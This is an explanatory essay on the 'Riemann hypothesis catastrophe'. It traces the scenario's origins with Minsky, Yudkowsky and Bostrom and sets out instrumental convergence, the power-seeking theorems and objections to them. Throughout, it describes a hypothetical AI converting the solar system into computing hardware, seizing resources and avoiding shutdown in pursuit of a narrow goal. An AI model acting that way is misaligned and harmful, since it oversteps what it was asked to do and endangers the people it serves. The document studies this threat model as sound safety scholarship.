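# The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe and language models that solve mathematics

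## What is the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, and who proposed it?

The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence. Someone gives a very capable AI the single task of settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question in mathematics, and the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware to do it. This kills everyone on Earth, though nobody asked for that and the AI has no ill will toward anyone.

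On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the help of Claude, the company's language model. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two organisations that work with Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, certified the result a day later. No catastrophe accompanied the proof, but whether that counts against the thought experiment depends on the version, because its authors have worded it in several ways that do not all mean the same thing.

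### The Riemann hypothesis

A prime number is a whole number above 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. There are infinitely many primes, and they are spaced irregularly. The numbers 101, 103, 107 and 109 are all prime, but there are no primes between 113 and 127. Over longer ranges, primes thin out steadily, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many lie below any given number. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how large the error in this estimate can become.

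In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann tied the error to the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this function is the endless sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler had shown in the previous century that the same quantity equals a product with one factor for each prime:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 1/2ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/3ˢ) × 1/(1 − 1/5ˢ) × …

That is why a sum over all whole numbers holds information about the primes. Riemann then let s be a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part and corresponds to a point on a plane. He extended the function to every point on that plane except s = 1, where it has no finite value.

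A zero of a function is an input at which its value is 0. The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* gives the example of x − 4, which has a zero at x = 4. The zeta function has infinitely many zeros. Mathematicians call those at −2, −4, −6 and so on trivial because they follow directly from the function's symmetry. All the others lie in the vertical strip of the complex plane where the real part is between 0 and 1. Riemann found that the few he checked had a real part of exactly one half, and the Riemann hypothesis is his suggestion that all of them do.

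Riemann found an exact formula that uses the non-trivial zeros to count the primes up to x. Each zero adds a wave to the formula, and the zero's real part sets how fast the wave grows. A zero with real part 0.7, for example, would add swings that grow roughly like x to the power 0.7. Zeros off the line at one half come in mirror pairs on either side of it, so a zero at 0.3 would mean there is another at 0.7. The primes are therefore as regular as they can be if all the zeros lie on the line, in which case the error in estimating their number grows no faster than about the square root of x, up to a logarithmic factor.

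Nobody could have proved this by checking zeros one at a time, because there are infinitely many, though a single counterexample would have refuted it. Mathematicians badly wanted an answer. The Irish Times repeats David Hilbert's remark that if he woke after a thousand years' sleep, he would first ask whether anyone had proved the hypothesis. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on a list of seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) recounts. The hypothesis suits the thought experiment because a sensible person might well ask a machine to settle it, and it is hard to see how the answer could hurt anyone.

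### Computronium

The hardware in most versions of the story is computronium. Pablo's entry *Computronium* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki defines it as physical resources arranged into the best substrate for computing. Since the word describes an arrangement, not a particular material, rock, seawater and human bodies would all count as raw material.

The concept is hypothetical, but Yudkowsky (2001) gives estimates for it in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, using figures from the engineer Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) for a mechanical computer with rods of diamond-like material, each a few thousand atoms in size. One kilogram of this machinery would perform about 10²¹ operations a second, compared with roughly 10¹⁷ for a human brain by the same reckoning, so it would match about ten thousand brains. Yudkowsky treats this as a lower bound on what atom-by-atom manufacture would allow.

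The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimates the computing possible at the scale of a whole solar system in a note on page 278 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Bostrom calculates that at room temperature, a power supply of 10²⁶ watts, about the Sun's output, would allow about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Nobody has built anything close to either machine, but the numbers show why an agent that wanted computing above all else might try to use the planets for it, beyond the world's existing data centres.

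### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only because it expects the result to help with something else. Yudkowsky calls the first a supergoal and the second a subgoal. The glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* gives the example of wanting a wet sponge. Putting a dry sponge in water is then a subgoal, and the wet sponge is probably a subgoal of some further aim. A subgoal is valuable only because the agent expects it to lead to another goal, so if the sponge turns out to be waterproof, there is no reason to put it in water.

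One task can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. A mathematician may work on the Riemann hypothesis out of a desire to know the answer, for the million dollars, or to please a supervisor, and from outside the three might look alike for years. They would act differently if the work began to threaten something else. The one who wanted the money would give up once the work cost more than the prize, while someone who cared about nothing except the answer would have no such reason to stop. In the thought experiment, building computronium is always an instrumental goal, but versions differ on whether solving the mathematics is a final goal or an instrumental one.

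### Who said it first

People usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their university textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, that Minsky "once suggested" that an AI program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might end up taking over all of Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. They don't give a date for the remark.

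Yudkowsky also credits Minsky. He recalls in the glossary, on page 264, that he first heard this version of the scenario from Minsky, in slightly different words. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Yudkowsky's text on 15 June 2001, so if he remembers correctly, Minsky must have suggested the scenario before then.

No text by Minsky that contains the scenario has turned up. The nearest lead is a 1984 work of his that Muehlhauser (2012) lists among earlier discussions of human-level AI and its consequences, but the listing is no evidence that the work includes the Riemann hypothesis. Both reports are consistent with a remark that Minsky could have made in conversation or in a talk. The attribution to him is fairly safe, provided that the textbook's account is not based on Yudkowsky's. It is unclear from these reports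 whether Minsky spoke of the Earth or the solar system, or whether he considered the scenario a forecast, a warning or a joke.

The name can be traced more confidently, at least as far back as Yudkowsky. He titles a passage on page 91 "The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" and describes the story as a variant of one of the failures people asked about most often. On page 6, he has an imaginary sceptic raise it as an objection to a one-paragraph definition of "Friendly" AI, his term for AI that benefits people and does not harm them. So he was evidently answering an argument already in circulation. The glossary also mentions a related novel, James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979).

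### How the wording changed

On page 91, someone asks an AI to solve the hypothesis, and it converts the solar system as a subgoal. Yudkowsky is inconsistent about the extent of the damage, since on page 270 the AI converts all the matter in the universe. There he calls the person who made the request an "(ex-)petitioner", a joke about that person now being dead.

Bostrom's version is on page 123 of *Superintelligence*. His AI has the final goal of "evaluating" the hypothesis, and it transforms the solar system into computronium, including the bodies of the people who had once cared about the answer. In note 8 to that chapter, on page 282, Bostrom credits Minsky and cites page 1039 of the 2010 edition of Russell and Norvig. These cannot be his only sources, because Russell and Norvig's version mentions the Earth and supercomputers instead of the solar system and computronium. Those two details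 and the title "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe" are all in Yudkowsky's text, written thirteen years before *Superintelligence*. Bostrom cites other work by Yudkowsky in the same book, and he probably combined Yudkowsky's version with Russell and Norvig's.

Later retellings changed the story further. alexvermeer started the wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers discuss AI safety. The entry first described someone asking the AI to "solve" the hypothesis, and an edit later changed the word to "prove". The entry also weakens Yudkowsky's recollection to the claim that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. GreaterWrong's copy of the entry dates the last edit to September 2020. The Alignment Forum's separate entry on computronium makes solving the hypothesis the AI's "terminal value", or final goal, and has the AI convert all available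 mass.

| Version | What the AI has to do | Standing of the task | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky, as Russell and Norvig report him | Solve the hypothesis | The program's goal; they do not say whether it has others | All the resources of Earth |
| Yudkowsky, page 91 | Solve it | A request from a person | All matter in the solar system |
| Bostrom, page 123 | Evaluate it | Final goal | The solar system |
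| Alignment Forum, scenario entry | Prove it | A request | All matter in the solar system |
| Alignment Forum, computronium entry | Solve it | Final goal | All available mass |

The verbs differ slightly in meaning. A disproof would have satisfied an AI told to solve or evaluate the hypothesis, and Bostrom says explicitly that either a proof or a disproof is the intended outcome. If the hypothesis had been false, an AI told to prove it could never have succeeded, however much hardware it had, because a sound system of logic contains no proof of a false statement. The hypothesis turned out to be true, but nobody knew that when they wrote the scenario down.

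Whether the task is a request or a final goal matters much more. An AI that works on the hypothesis because somebody asked has some further reason for doing what people ask, and Yudkowsky points out that converting the solar system would go against that reason, most likely by killing the person who wanted the proof. This would be a mistake by the AI's own standards. He compares it to putting on your shoes before your socks. If the hypothesis is the only thing the AI cares about, as in Bostrom's version, the same act is not a mistake, because nothing in the AI's goals counts against it. Yudkowsky also considers this case, on page 92, and blames the people who built an AI with such a goal. Anyone who cites the scenario as a single prediction is therefore treating two different stories as one, since the AI makes a mistake only in the first.

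The amount of matter is the least important difference between the versions. Losing control of the Earth's resources would be enough of a disaster, and the larger figures mainly mean that the story requires more advanced technology. In Russell and Norvig's version, the AI has to be able to seize power and build more machines of a kind that already exists, while in the computronium versions it must also be able to take planets apart.

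### The contrast with the paperclip maximiser

The better-known paperclip thought experiment has the same structure. A factory AI has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts first the Earth and then increasingly large parts of the universe into paperclips. Bostrom used this example in "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003), two years after Yudkowsky's text, and placed it directly below the Riemann case in *Superintelligence*.

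Bostrom sees two ways a paperclip-making AI could cause harm. It may cover the world with mines, factories and power plants for making paperclips. He calls this infrastructure profusion, in which an agent turns much of the reachable universe into equipment for its goal and ruins humanity's prospects as a side effect. Or the sheer number of paperclips may do the damage. He classes that as perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves what its goal literally specifies in a way its makers never wanted. One of his examples is an AI that has to maximize human pleasure and does so by copying people's minds into computers and replaying one minute of drugged bliss forever.

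In the Riemann case, only the infrastructure can do the harm. A proof is a text, and even Alpöge's, at 17 million lines of code, fits in a file on a disk. A second copy would add nothing to the answer. The paperclip outcome can be blamed on a greedy order to make "as many as possible", a phrase that a more careful person might have left out, but the Riemann instruction contains no such phrase. Inspecting the proof would give no warning either, because the AI in the story could hand over a flawless one.

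## Why would a question with a finite answer call for unlimited resources?

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is finite, so if an agent that has one still wants a solar system's worth of hardware, the reason must lie in how it pursues the answer. Bostrom (2014) argues in *Superintelligence* that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources, and that an agent that maximises its chance of success always has that reason.

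### Why almost any goal favours more resources

The first step is the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom states on page 109. Certain things would help an agent achieve its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. For example, an agent that wants something to happen next year has a reason to be around then, even if it doesn't value its own life. If the thesis is true, people can predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

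Bostrom argues on pages 113 and 114 that even an AI with no social rivals would have reason to acquire more than the computing it needs to run its own mind. Humans don't obviously fit this pattern, since most never try to own everything, and he notes that much human accumulation is about status, mates and influence. But with mature technology, an agent could turn plain matter and energy to nearly any purpose, such as running itself faster, keeping backups or building defences. Resources would also become easier to acquire. Bostrom imagines space probes that build copies of themselves, so the agent would need only one successful launch, and even a very small benefit would justify the effort.

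Bostrom applies the same reasoning to an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet. It could use the rest of the cosmos to build computers that work out better ways to run the region, and fortifications to protect it. He accepts that each addition may help much less than the one before, but he expects additions to keep getting easier to make too. A mathematical question is an extreme case of diminishing returns, because once the agent has a proof, there is very little left to improve.

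### Why the agent would not stop at an answer

Bostrom's second step is to argue that "very little" is always more than zero. He begins on page 122 with an AI whose only goal is a high reward signal and which has taken control of that signal. He argues that the AI would stay interested in the world even after setting the signal to maximum, just as a heroin addict still has to secure the supply. It would value anything that made the signal last longer or less likely to fail, and it could always add another backup. If it ran out of ideas for backups, it could build more computers to search for dangers it had overlooked.

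He then tries to limit the paperclip AI's production by changing its goal from making as many paperclips as possible to making at least one million. The AI would still have a reason to continue after making a million, because a sensible Bayesian agent, meaning one that holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, never puts the probability of failure at exactly zero. Its evidence that the million clips exist comes from its sensors and memory, and either could be wrong. Making more clips would reduce the chance that it had fallen short, and nothing in its goal counts against making them.

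An AI asked for exactly one million paperclips stops manufacturing at that number, because extra clips would harm the goal. But it keeps recounting the clips and inspecting each one in case some fail to meet the specification. It might also build computronium to think harder about obscure ways it could have gone wrong. Allowing any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000 makes a small miscount harmless, but the AI still can't be certain that the true total lies in the range.

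All these rewordings leave the AI looking for the best possible plan. In Bostrom's last attempt, on page 125, the AI instead accepts the first plan it finds that offers at least a 95% chance of a million paperclips. An agent that settles for "good enough" is called a satisficer. Bostrom objects that nobody knows which plan the AI will find first. It might be "do whatever makes success most probable", which easily passes the 95% test, so the AI would adopt it.

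This objection is weaker than the others. In the earlier versions, the drive to continue follows from the agent's goal and the way it chooses, but here it follows from an unlucky order of search. An AI that considered plans needing few resources before those needing many would find the single-factory plan first. Bostrom claims only that a sensible plan is not guaranteed, which is true but far from enough to make the disaster likely.

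Bostrom's point about uncertainty also applies to the Riemann hypothesis. A valid proof is certain in a way that a count of paperclips is not, but whether the agent has a valid proof is a fact about the world, and the agent could be wrong about it. The checking program may contain a bug, a memory chip may have flipped a bit, or someone may have written the hypothesis down incorrectly, so that the file proves a different statement. Checking the proof in Lean greatly reduces these doubts but does not remove them all.

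### What the last check is worth

Bostrom adds that the agent has nothing to lose by continuing. Suppose the agent's utility, the number it tries to make as large as possible, is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then its confidence that the answer is right. If that confidence is 0.999999 and a bigger computer would raise it to 0.9999999, the gain is 0.0000009. If the utility function contains nothing else, the agent builds the computer, because nothing offsets even this small gain.

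If the computer carries a penalty of 0.000001 on the same scale, the agent would gain 0.0000009 and lose 0.000001 by using it, so it stops. Neither result depends on the size or difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis. An agent that had to decide whether 91 is prime would face the same choice, and without a penalty it too would go on checking forever.

Since utility can't exceed 1, all further checks together can add no more than the remaining doubt, here 0.000001. This limit is a real advantage of asking a question with one answer over ordering as many paperclips as possible, where every additional planet yields more clips. If killing everyone reduced utility by more than 1, no amount of mathematical certainty could make up for it.

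A small penalty has much less effect. The table applies the same penalty of 0.000001 at earlier stages, assuming that the bigger computer raises the agent's confidence by the amounts given.

| Confidence before | Confidence after | Gain | No cost | Cost of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Build | Build |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.009 | Build | Build |
| 0.99999 | 0.999999 | 0.000009 | Build | Build |
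| 0.999999 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000009 | Build | Stop |

This penalty would end the pointless rechecking, but it wouldn't protect anyone while the agent was still looking for a proof. To do that, it would have to outweigh the value of reducing the agent's doubt at the start, when the agent may have no idea whether the hypothesis is true. Bostrom allows for a remedy of this kind by exempting an AI whose goal penalises plans with very wide effects on the world, though he warns that it is much easier to believe one has found a safe specification than to find one.

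Expansion could also reduce the agent's chances of answering the question. If it tried to seize the Earth and failed, people might switch it off before it reported anything. An agent that cared only about the answer would therefore have a reason to work quietly with the computers it already had. Bostrom avoids this difficulty by assuming that the agent has a decisive strategic advantage, so nobody can stop it.

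Yudkowsky had taken a different view in 2001, remarking that once an agent has met a once-off goal, its continued existence serves no goal. Settling the Riemann hypothesis is a once-off goal, so on this view an agent that has finished has no reason to stay switched on, let alone to expand. The obvious reply is that an agent that is never sure it has finished can always find a use for another day. The disagreement is about what counts as finished. A journal's referee accepts a proof when the evidence reaches some standard and then moves on. An AI built to do the same would behave as Yudkowsky describes. Endless checking requires an AI like Bostrom's, which treats the question as unsettled for as long as any doubt exists.

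### How much hardware helps a proof

The table is based on the assumption that more computing raises the agent's confidence. Whether more computing would help find a proof depends on how the agent searches.

The crudest method is to write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and check whether each one is a proof. With an alphabet of 64 symbols there are 64ⁿ strings of length n, so every additional symbol multiplies the work by 64. Suppose that the agent increases its computing by a factor of 10³⁰. That is roughly the gap between a human brain and Bostrom's Sun-powered machine, although the estimates for the two don't measure quite the same thing. The increase in the length it can search is

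log 10³⁰ ÷ log 64 = 30 ÷ 1.806 ≈ 16.6

or about 17 symbols. That is shorter than most lines of code, and Alpöge's proof runs to millions of them. For a blind searcher, taking the solar system apart would be almost useless.

One reply in defense of the scenario is that the argument requires only a gain greater than zero. A few proofs will lie within those 17 symbols, and an agent that loses nothing by searching will take even a minute chance of finding one.

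The other reply is better, because no competent mathematician searches blindly. If the agent could rule out all but two possible continuations at every step, the same 10³⁰-fold increase in computing would add about 100 symbols instead of 17. It could also break the problem into lemmas, smaller results that it proves separately and then combines. The effort for separate lemmas adds up, whereas the effort for one long string multiplies with each symbol. A thousand equally difficult lemmas take a thousand times as long as one, so 10³⁰ times more computing would let the agent prove 10³⁰ times as many. Extra machines could therefore be extremely useful to such an agent.

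But a better searcher also needs fewer machines. An agent that can see which lemmas are worth proving may settle the question on the hardware it has, and then need only to recheck the proof. Extra hardware matters most to an agent that can use it well but can't find the answer without it. The AI in the story can outwit everyone on Earth and dismantle planets, so it might be able to do the mathematics without more hardware. In that case, the only remaining reasons to build computronium are the last millionth of doubt about the answer and the lack of any penalty for using resources.

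### The power-seeking theorem

Bostrom offers no proof of instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a limited version of it and mentions Minsky's Riemann example as an instance of the worry it addresses.

Their model is a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe an agent that acts step by step. The world can be in a finite number of states. At each step the agent chooses an action, which leads to a new state, perhaps partly by chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent cares about later rewards, with values near 1 for a patient agent. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most discounted reward possible.

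Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state s, they write

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The average runs over many possible reward functions. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

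Their main example is an agent that can shut down forever, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. In the right-hand room, it can stay for good in either of two places. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The right-hand room offers the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, the agent can stay in one place but can visit the other only every second step, so its power there is 7/12 if it is very patient.

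Averages like these depend on which rewards one considers likely, and Turner and colleagues wanted a result that holds regardless. They take any reward function and shuffle it, so that the same rewards go to different states. Every option on the left has a match on the right, so if a function makes left better than right, swapping the rewards of matching states produces one that makes right better than left. At least as many of the shuffled versions therefore favour right, which has more options, as favour left. Turner and colleagues use "most" in this sense when they write that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

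The proof needs the larger set of options to contain an exact copy of the smaller one, and the paper acknowledges that few environments meet this condition. A more widely applicable result covers agents that maximize only their average reward over an endless future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular resting place, meaning a state where they could stay forever, and shutdown is usually only one of many. If there are four resting places, including shutdown, and a single reward is placed in one of them, three of the four possible placements lead the agent away from shutdown. Similarly, in Pac-Man, "game over" is a dead end while survival leaves thousands of possible futures, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

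The theorem does not cover whether agents take resources from others. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else. Their results also concern optimal policies in finite, fully observable worlds, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal. They give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Turner had already softened an earlier claim in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he calls one of the links he had found between power-seeking and instrumental convergence "a bit tautological".

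Another gap between the theorem and the Riemann scenario is that the theorem concerns how many shuffled goals would favour an action, while the scenario fixes one goal in advance. Whether that goal makes seizing the planet worthwhile depends on what the agent would gain and lose by its own utility function.

### Objections to the thesis

Bostrom moves from the claim that resources would help an agent to the claim that it will probably pursue them. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental divergence*, uses decision theory to test the second claim. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Whether to pursue something depends on what must be given up to get it, the risk of failure and the alternatives. An agent whose only goal is to bring someone a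 quart of milk as soon as possible has no use for better technology or a hoard of resources, because acquiring them would delay the milk.

Some people have answered that taking resources would have such small downsides for a superintelligence that it would always take them. Gallow responds that a downside is whatever an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the downsides small is already assuming something about its desires. This reply works against a claim about all intelligent agents, but less well against Bostrom's Riemann agent, which by stipulation wants only the answer and so can't regard people's deaths as a downside in themselves.

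Gallow also examines Sia, an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single decision between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, she is somewhat more likely to choose those with predictable results. This is because the value of an uncertain act is an average over many outcomes and so tends to be middling, while a predictable act is more often the best or the worst option. In one of Gallow's examples, this gives three acts chances of being chosen of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

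In a series of decisions, Sia tends to keep her desires and to make choices that lead to further choices. Suppose she can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for another prize tomorrow. If there are ten prizes with equal prospects, the chance that the first is her favourite is only one in ten, so she will probably wait. Turner and colleagues found a very similar tendency. Gallow denies, however, that this preference for further choices amounts to a drive to survive. Sia would tend to play Russian roulette if surviving it led to another choice and the safe option ended the game. Killing off humanity might even leave her with fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on her. He also finds no general bias towards gathering resources.

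Random desires are a fair test of the thesis when nobody knows what an AI wants. In the Riemann case we know the AI's only desire, so these probabilities don't apply directly. Gallow's requirement to count the downsides still applies, and it leads back to the missing term in the calculation.

Other philosophers question different parts of the thesis. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. If they are right, an agent could drop the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis halfway through without being instrumentally irrational. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines what it means to "promote" a goal, and its author doubts that the existing accounts support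 a dangerous form of convergence. The residual-doubt argument relies on a particular view of promotion, because it treats any rise in the probability of success, however tiny, as a reason to act.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) focuses on how far an agent would go to get resources. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, and he pursues some of it, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A catastrophe requires an agent that pursues resources to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which goes much further than wanting them.

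Thorstad accepts that training can give an AI the wrong goal. He cites an agent that put a bucket over its head because its goal was to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants. But he thinks such errors are nowhere near extreme enough to cause a catastrophe. For that, an AI would have to give far too little weight to disempowering people, or value its own goal so highly that it outweighed this concern. In the Riemann calculation, the goal can never be worth more than 1, so a large enough penalty for disempowering people would always outweigh it. The danger is that the penalty is too small or missing.

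He raises three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues:

- Turner and colleagues show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which is a different matter from wanting to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales would also seek power in their sense.
- A designer could change the result by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms do, so by the same theorem most reward functions would send the agent there to count sheep. If that works, the threat is easy to fix. If a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to its behaviour in the first place.
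- Shuffling an agent's values reveals little about the agent. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became one.

The last objection seems to me the most damaging, and Turner and colleagues partly anticipate it.

They note that their count gives every shuffle equal weight, although people may be much more likely to specify some reward functions than others. Elstner, a commenter in an online discussion of the theorems, grants that Turner's results concern a collection of possible agents and don't show that any given agent will seek power. He adds that later work by Victoria Krakovna applies more directly to particular trained agents. Thorstad expects many of his objections to apply to theorems that extend Turner's, but he doesn't work through Krakovna's in detail.

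An older theorem fits the Riemann agent better. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that divides the universe into regions. An agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region prefers to drain its resources whenever they would achieve more elsewhere. An AI that cares only about a proof is indifferent to the whole Earth in this way. The model makes explicit the role of having no penalty for using resources, but it gives no reason to expect that people will build an agent so indifferent.

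Thorstad doubts that they will. He complains that such models describe an agent that is intelligent enough to overpower humanity but doesn't understand why it shouldn't. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a language model may answer a hypothetical question differently from how it would act in pursuit of a goal. Bostrom grants on page 121 that an AI may know perfectly well what its programmers meant, but argues that it will care about their meaning only so far as this serves its final goal. The dispute is therefore about whether training makes an AI care about what people mean. The theorem of Turner and colleagues can't settle that, because their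 model leaves out training.

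## What did the scenario's authors claim would happen?

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both describe an AI that destroys the solar system while trying to answer a mathematical question, but describing such an AI is different from predicting that anyone will build one. The story can be used to support at least four claims. If an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis without causing a catastrophe, that would weaken some of them far more than others.

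| Reading | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | An agent that wants only the answer, looks for the best possible plan, pays no penalty for using resources and faces nobody able to stop it will turn everything in reach into computing hardware | An agent of exactly this kind that holds back, or a mistake in the argument |
| Warning | People who specify a task tend to leave out things they care about, and a capable AI may destroy those things while doing the task | Capable AIs that keep to unstated limits again and again, even where breaking them would help |
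| Agency claim | Any system that can solve very hard problems will be an agent that steers the world towards its goals | One system that solves such problems and is not such an agent |
| Forecast | The first systems to prove great theorems will seize resources on a catastrophic scale | A machine that proves a great theorem without causing a disaster |

Of these claims, the forecast is the easiest to refute and the conditional is the hardest. Someone can be certain of the conditional and still think a catastrophe unlikely. Suppose she gives each of its four conditions a one-half chance, regardless of whether the others hold. The chance that all four hold is then (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. To get from the conditional to the forecast, she needs a reason to expect the conditions to occur together. The agency claim is part of such a reason, because it implies that a great theorem-prover will have goals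 in the world. But it doesn't establish what those goals will be or whether the prover will be powerful enough to achieve them.

### An agent of one particular kind

Another report of Minsky's idea is also consistent with a conditional claim. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) mentions a conversation around 1990 in which Minsky observed that a narrow goal can lead to an enormous subgoal. In the example, an AI trying to play the best possible game of chess could convert all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler's account gives the idea a rough date, which Russell and Norvig's does not, but it describes a different task. Drexler does not report that Minsky estimated how likely anyone was to build such a machine.

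Bostrom argues on pages 122 and 123 that even a goal that seems self-limiting leads to unlimited expansion, provided that the agent maximises its utility and has a decisive strategic advantage. He then gives the example of an AI whose final goal is to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, and he exempts AIs whose goals penalise very wide effects on the world. On page 124 he adds that he does not claim that the failure is unavoidable.

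If any of these four conditions is missing, the argument for converting the solar system fails or becomes much weaker. Bostrom's claim in the Riemann passage is therefore conditional and quite narrow.

In 2001 Yudkowsky agreed that an AI whose only goal was to prove the theorem would be disastrous, but he thought it would have nothing left to pursue after the proof. He suggested in a footnote that it might then fall idle, lock on to some leftover subgoal, or act at random. Bostrom's agent would instead go on checking its work, so the two writers who did most to spread the scenario disagree about what the agent would do after finding a proof.

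Yudkowsky also wrote that subgoals common to many goals "are not a killer problem" for building a safe AI. He argued that a subgoal has no special force in one agent just because many others would share it. For instance, an AI whose goal is to end its own existence will not adopt the usual subgoal of survival. He thought the pattern of shared subgoals helps predict what an AI would do after its design had failed, explains why some useful behaviours need no special provision in the design, and suggests which behaviours programmers might cover with explicit injunctions.

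### Yudkowsky's two routes to disaster

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a "subgoal stomp", his term for a case in which pursuing a subgoal wrecks the supergoal it was meant to serve. He sees two obvious ways this could happen.

In one, the AI wants to fulfil people's requests but doesn't look far enough ahead. It may spend too little computing on checking the consequences of its plan, or it may not know enough to realise that dismantling the solar system would harm the inhabitants. Yudkowsky proposes a rough test to tell the AI when to think harder. He writes that checking how many grams of matter an action would affect is enough to show that this plan needs a great deal of checking. The test is less suited to smaller accidents, because an AI that took over other people's computers to work on a proof would move almost no matter.

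He also expects such mistakes to be much rarer in more intelligent AIs. An AI that can convert the solar system should be able to notice that doing so is unfriendly. And if such oversights were a serious problem, he reasons, researchers would see many harmless ones in the laboratory, so the catastrophe would not surprise them. These arguments apply only to an AI that already wants to serve people, because one that didn't care about them could notice the harm and carry on.

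In the other route, the builders make proving the theorem the AI's direct supergoal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky calls this "sheer gibbering stupidity". The builders want the proof for some further reason, but they leave that reason out when they give the AI the task. The AI's goals therefore don't reflect that someone has to be there to receive the answer, or that the builders don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people.

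Yudkowsky treats the extreme case as absurd, but he thinks milder forms of the same error are common. People who worry about controlling AI often propose making some rule or task a supergoal, because they see any dependence on context as a loophole for the AI to exploit. He answers that this doesn't make the AI more likely to understand what they mean, and that it throws away the context that connected the task to what they wanted. The passage supports its warning well, because it explains what a designer leaves out by writing down a bare command.

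He was hopeful that designers could do better. In his reply to the sceptic on page 6, he points out that the story is shocking only because everyone in the audience, including the sceptic, can tell that the AI has behaved badly. People use a lot of mental complexity to make that judgement. If an AI could fully understand the same complexity, designers might not need to make any compromise.

Bostrom is more pessimistic about the same problem. He writes on page 122 that even if people think as hard as they can and find no harmful way to achieve a proposed goal, they should still worry that a superintelligence will find one. That is reasonable advice about something far cleverer than its designers, but it makes his version of the warning very hard to test on less capable systems, because an ordinary program's good behavior is only weak evidence of how a superintelligence would interpret the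 same goal.

### Whether anyone made the forecast

None of these texts predicts that the first machine to prove a great theorem will seize the world's resources. Yudkowsky's passage comes closest to a testable prediction in its remark about the laboratory, where he expected small failures before any large one. He expected this only if oversights are a serious problem, so a record with many small failures or with none could fit the prediction. A sudden catastrophe with no earlier signs would refute it.

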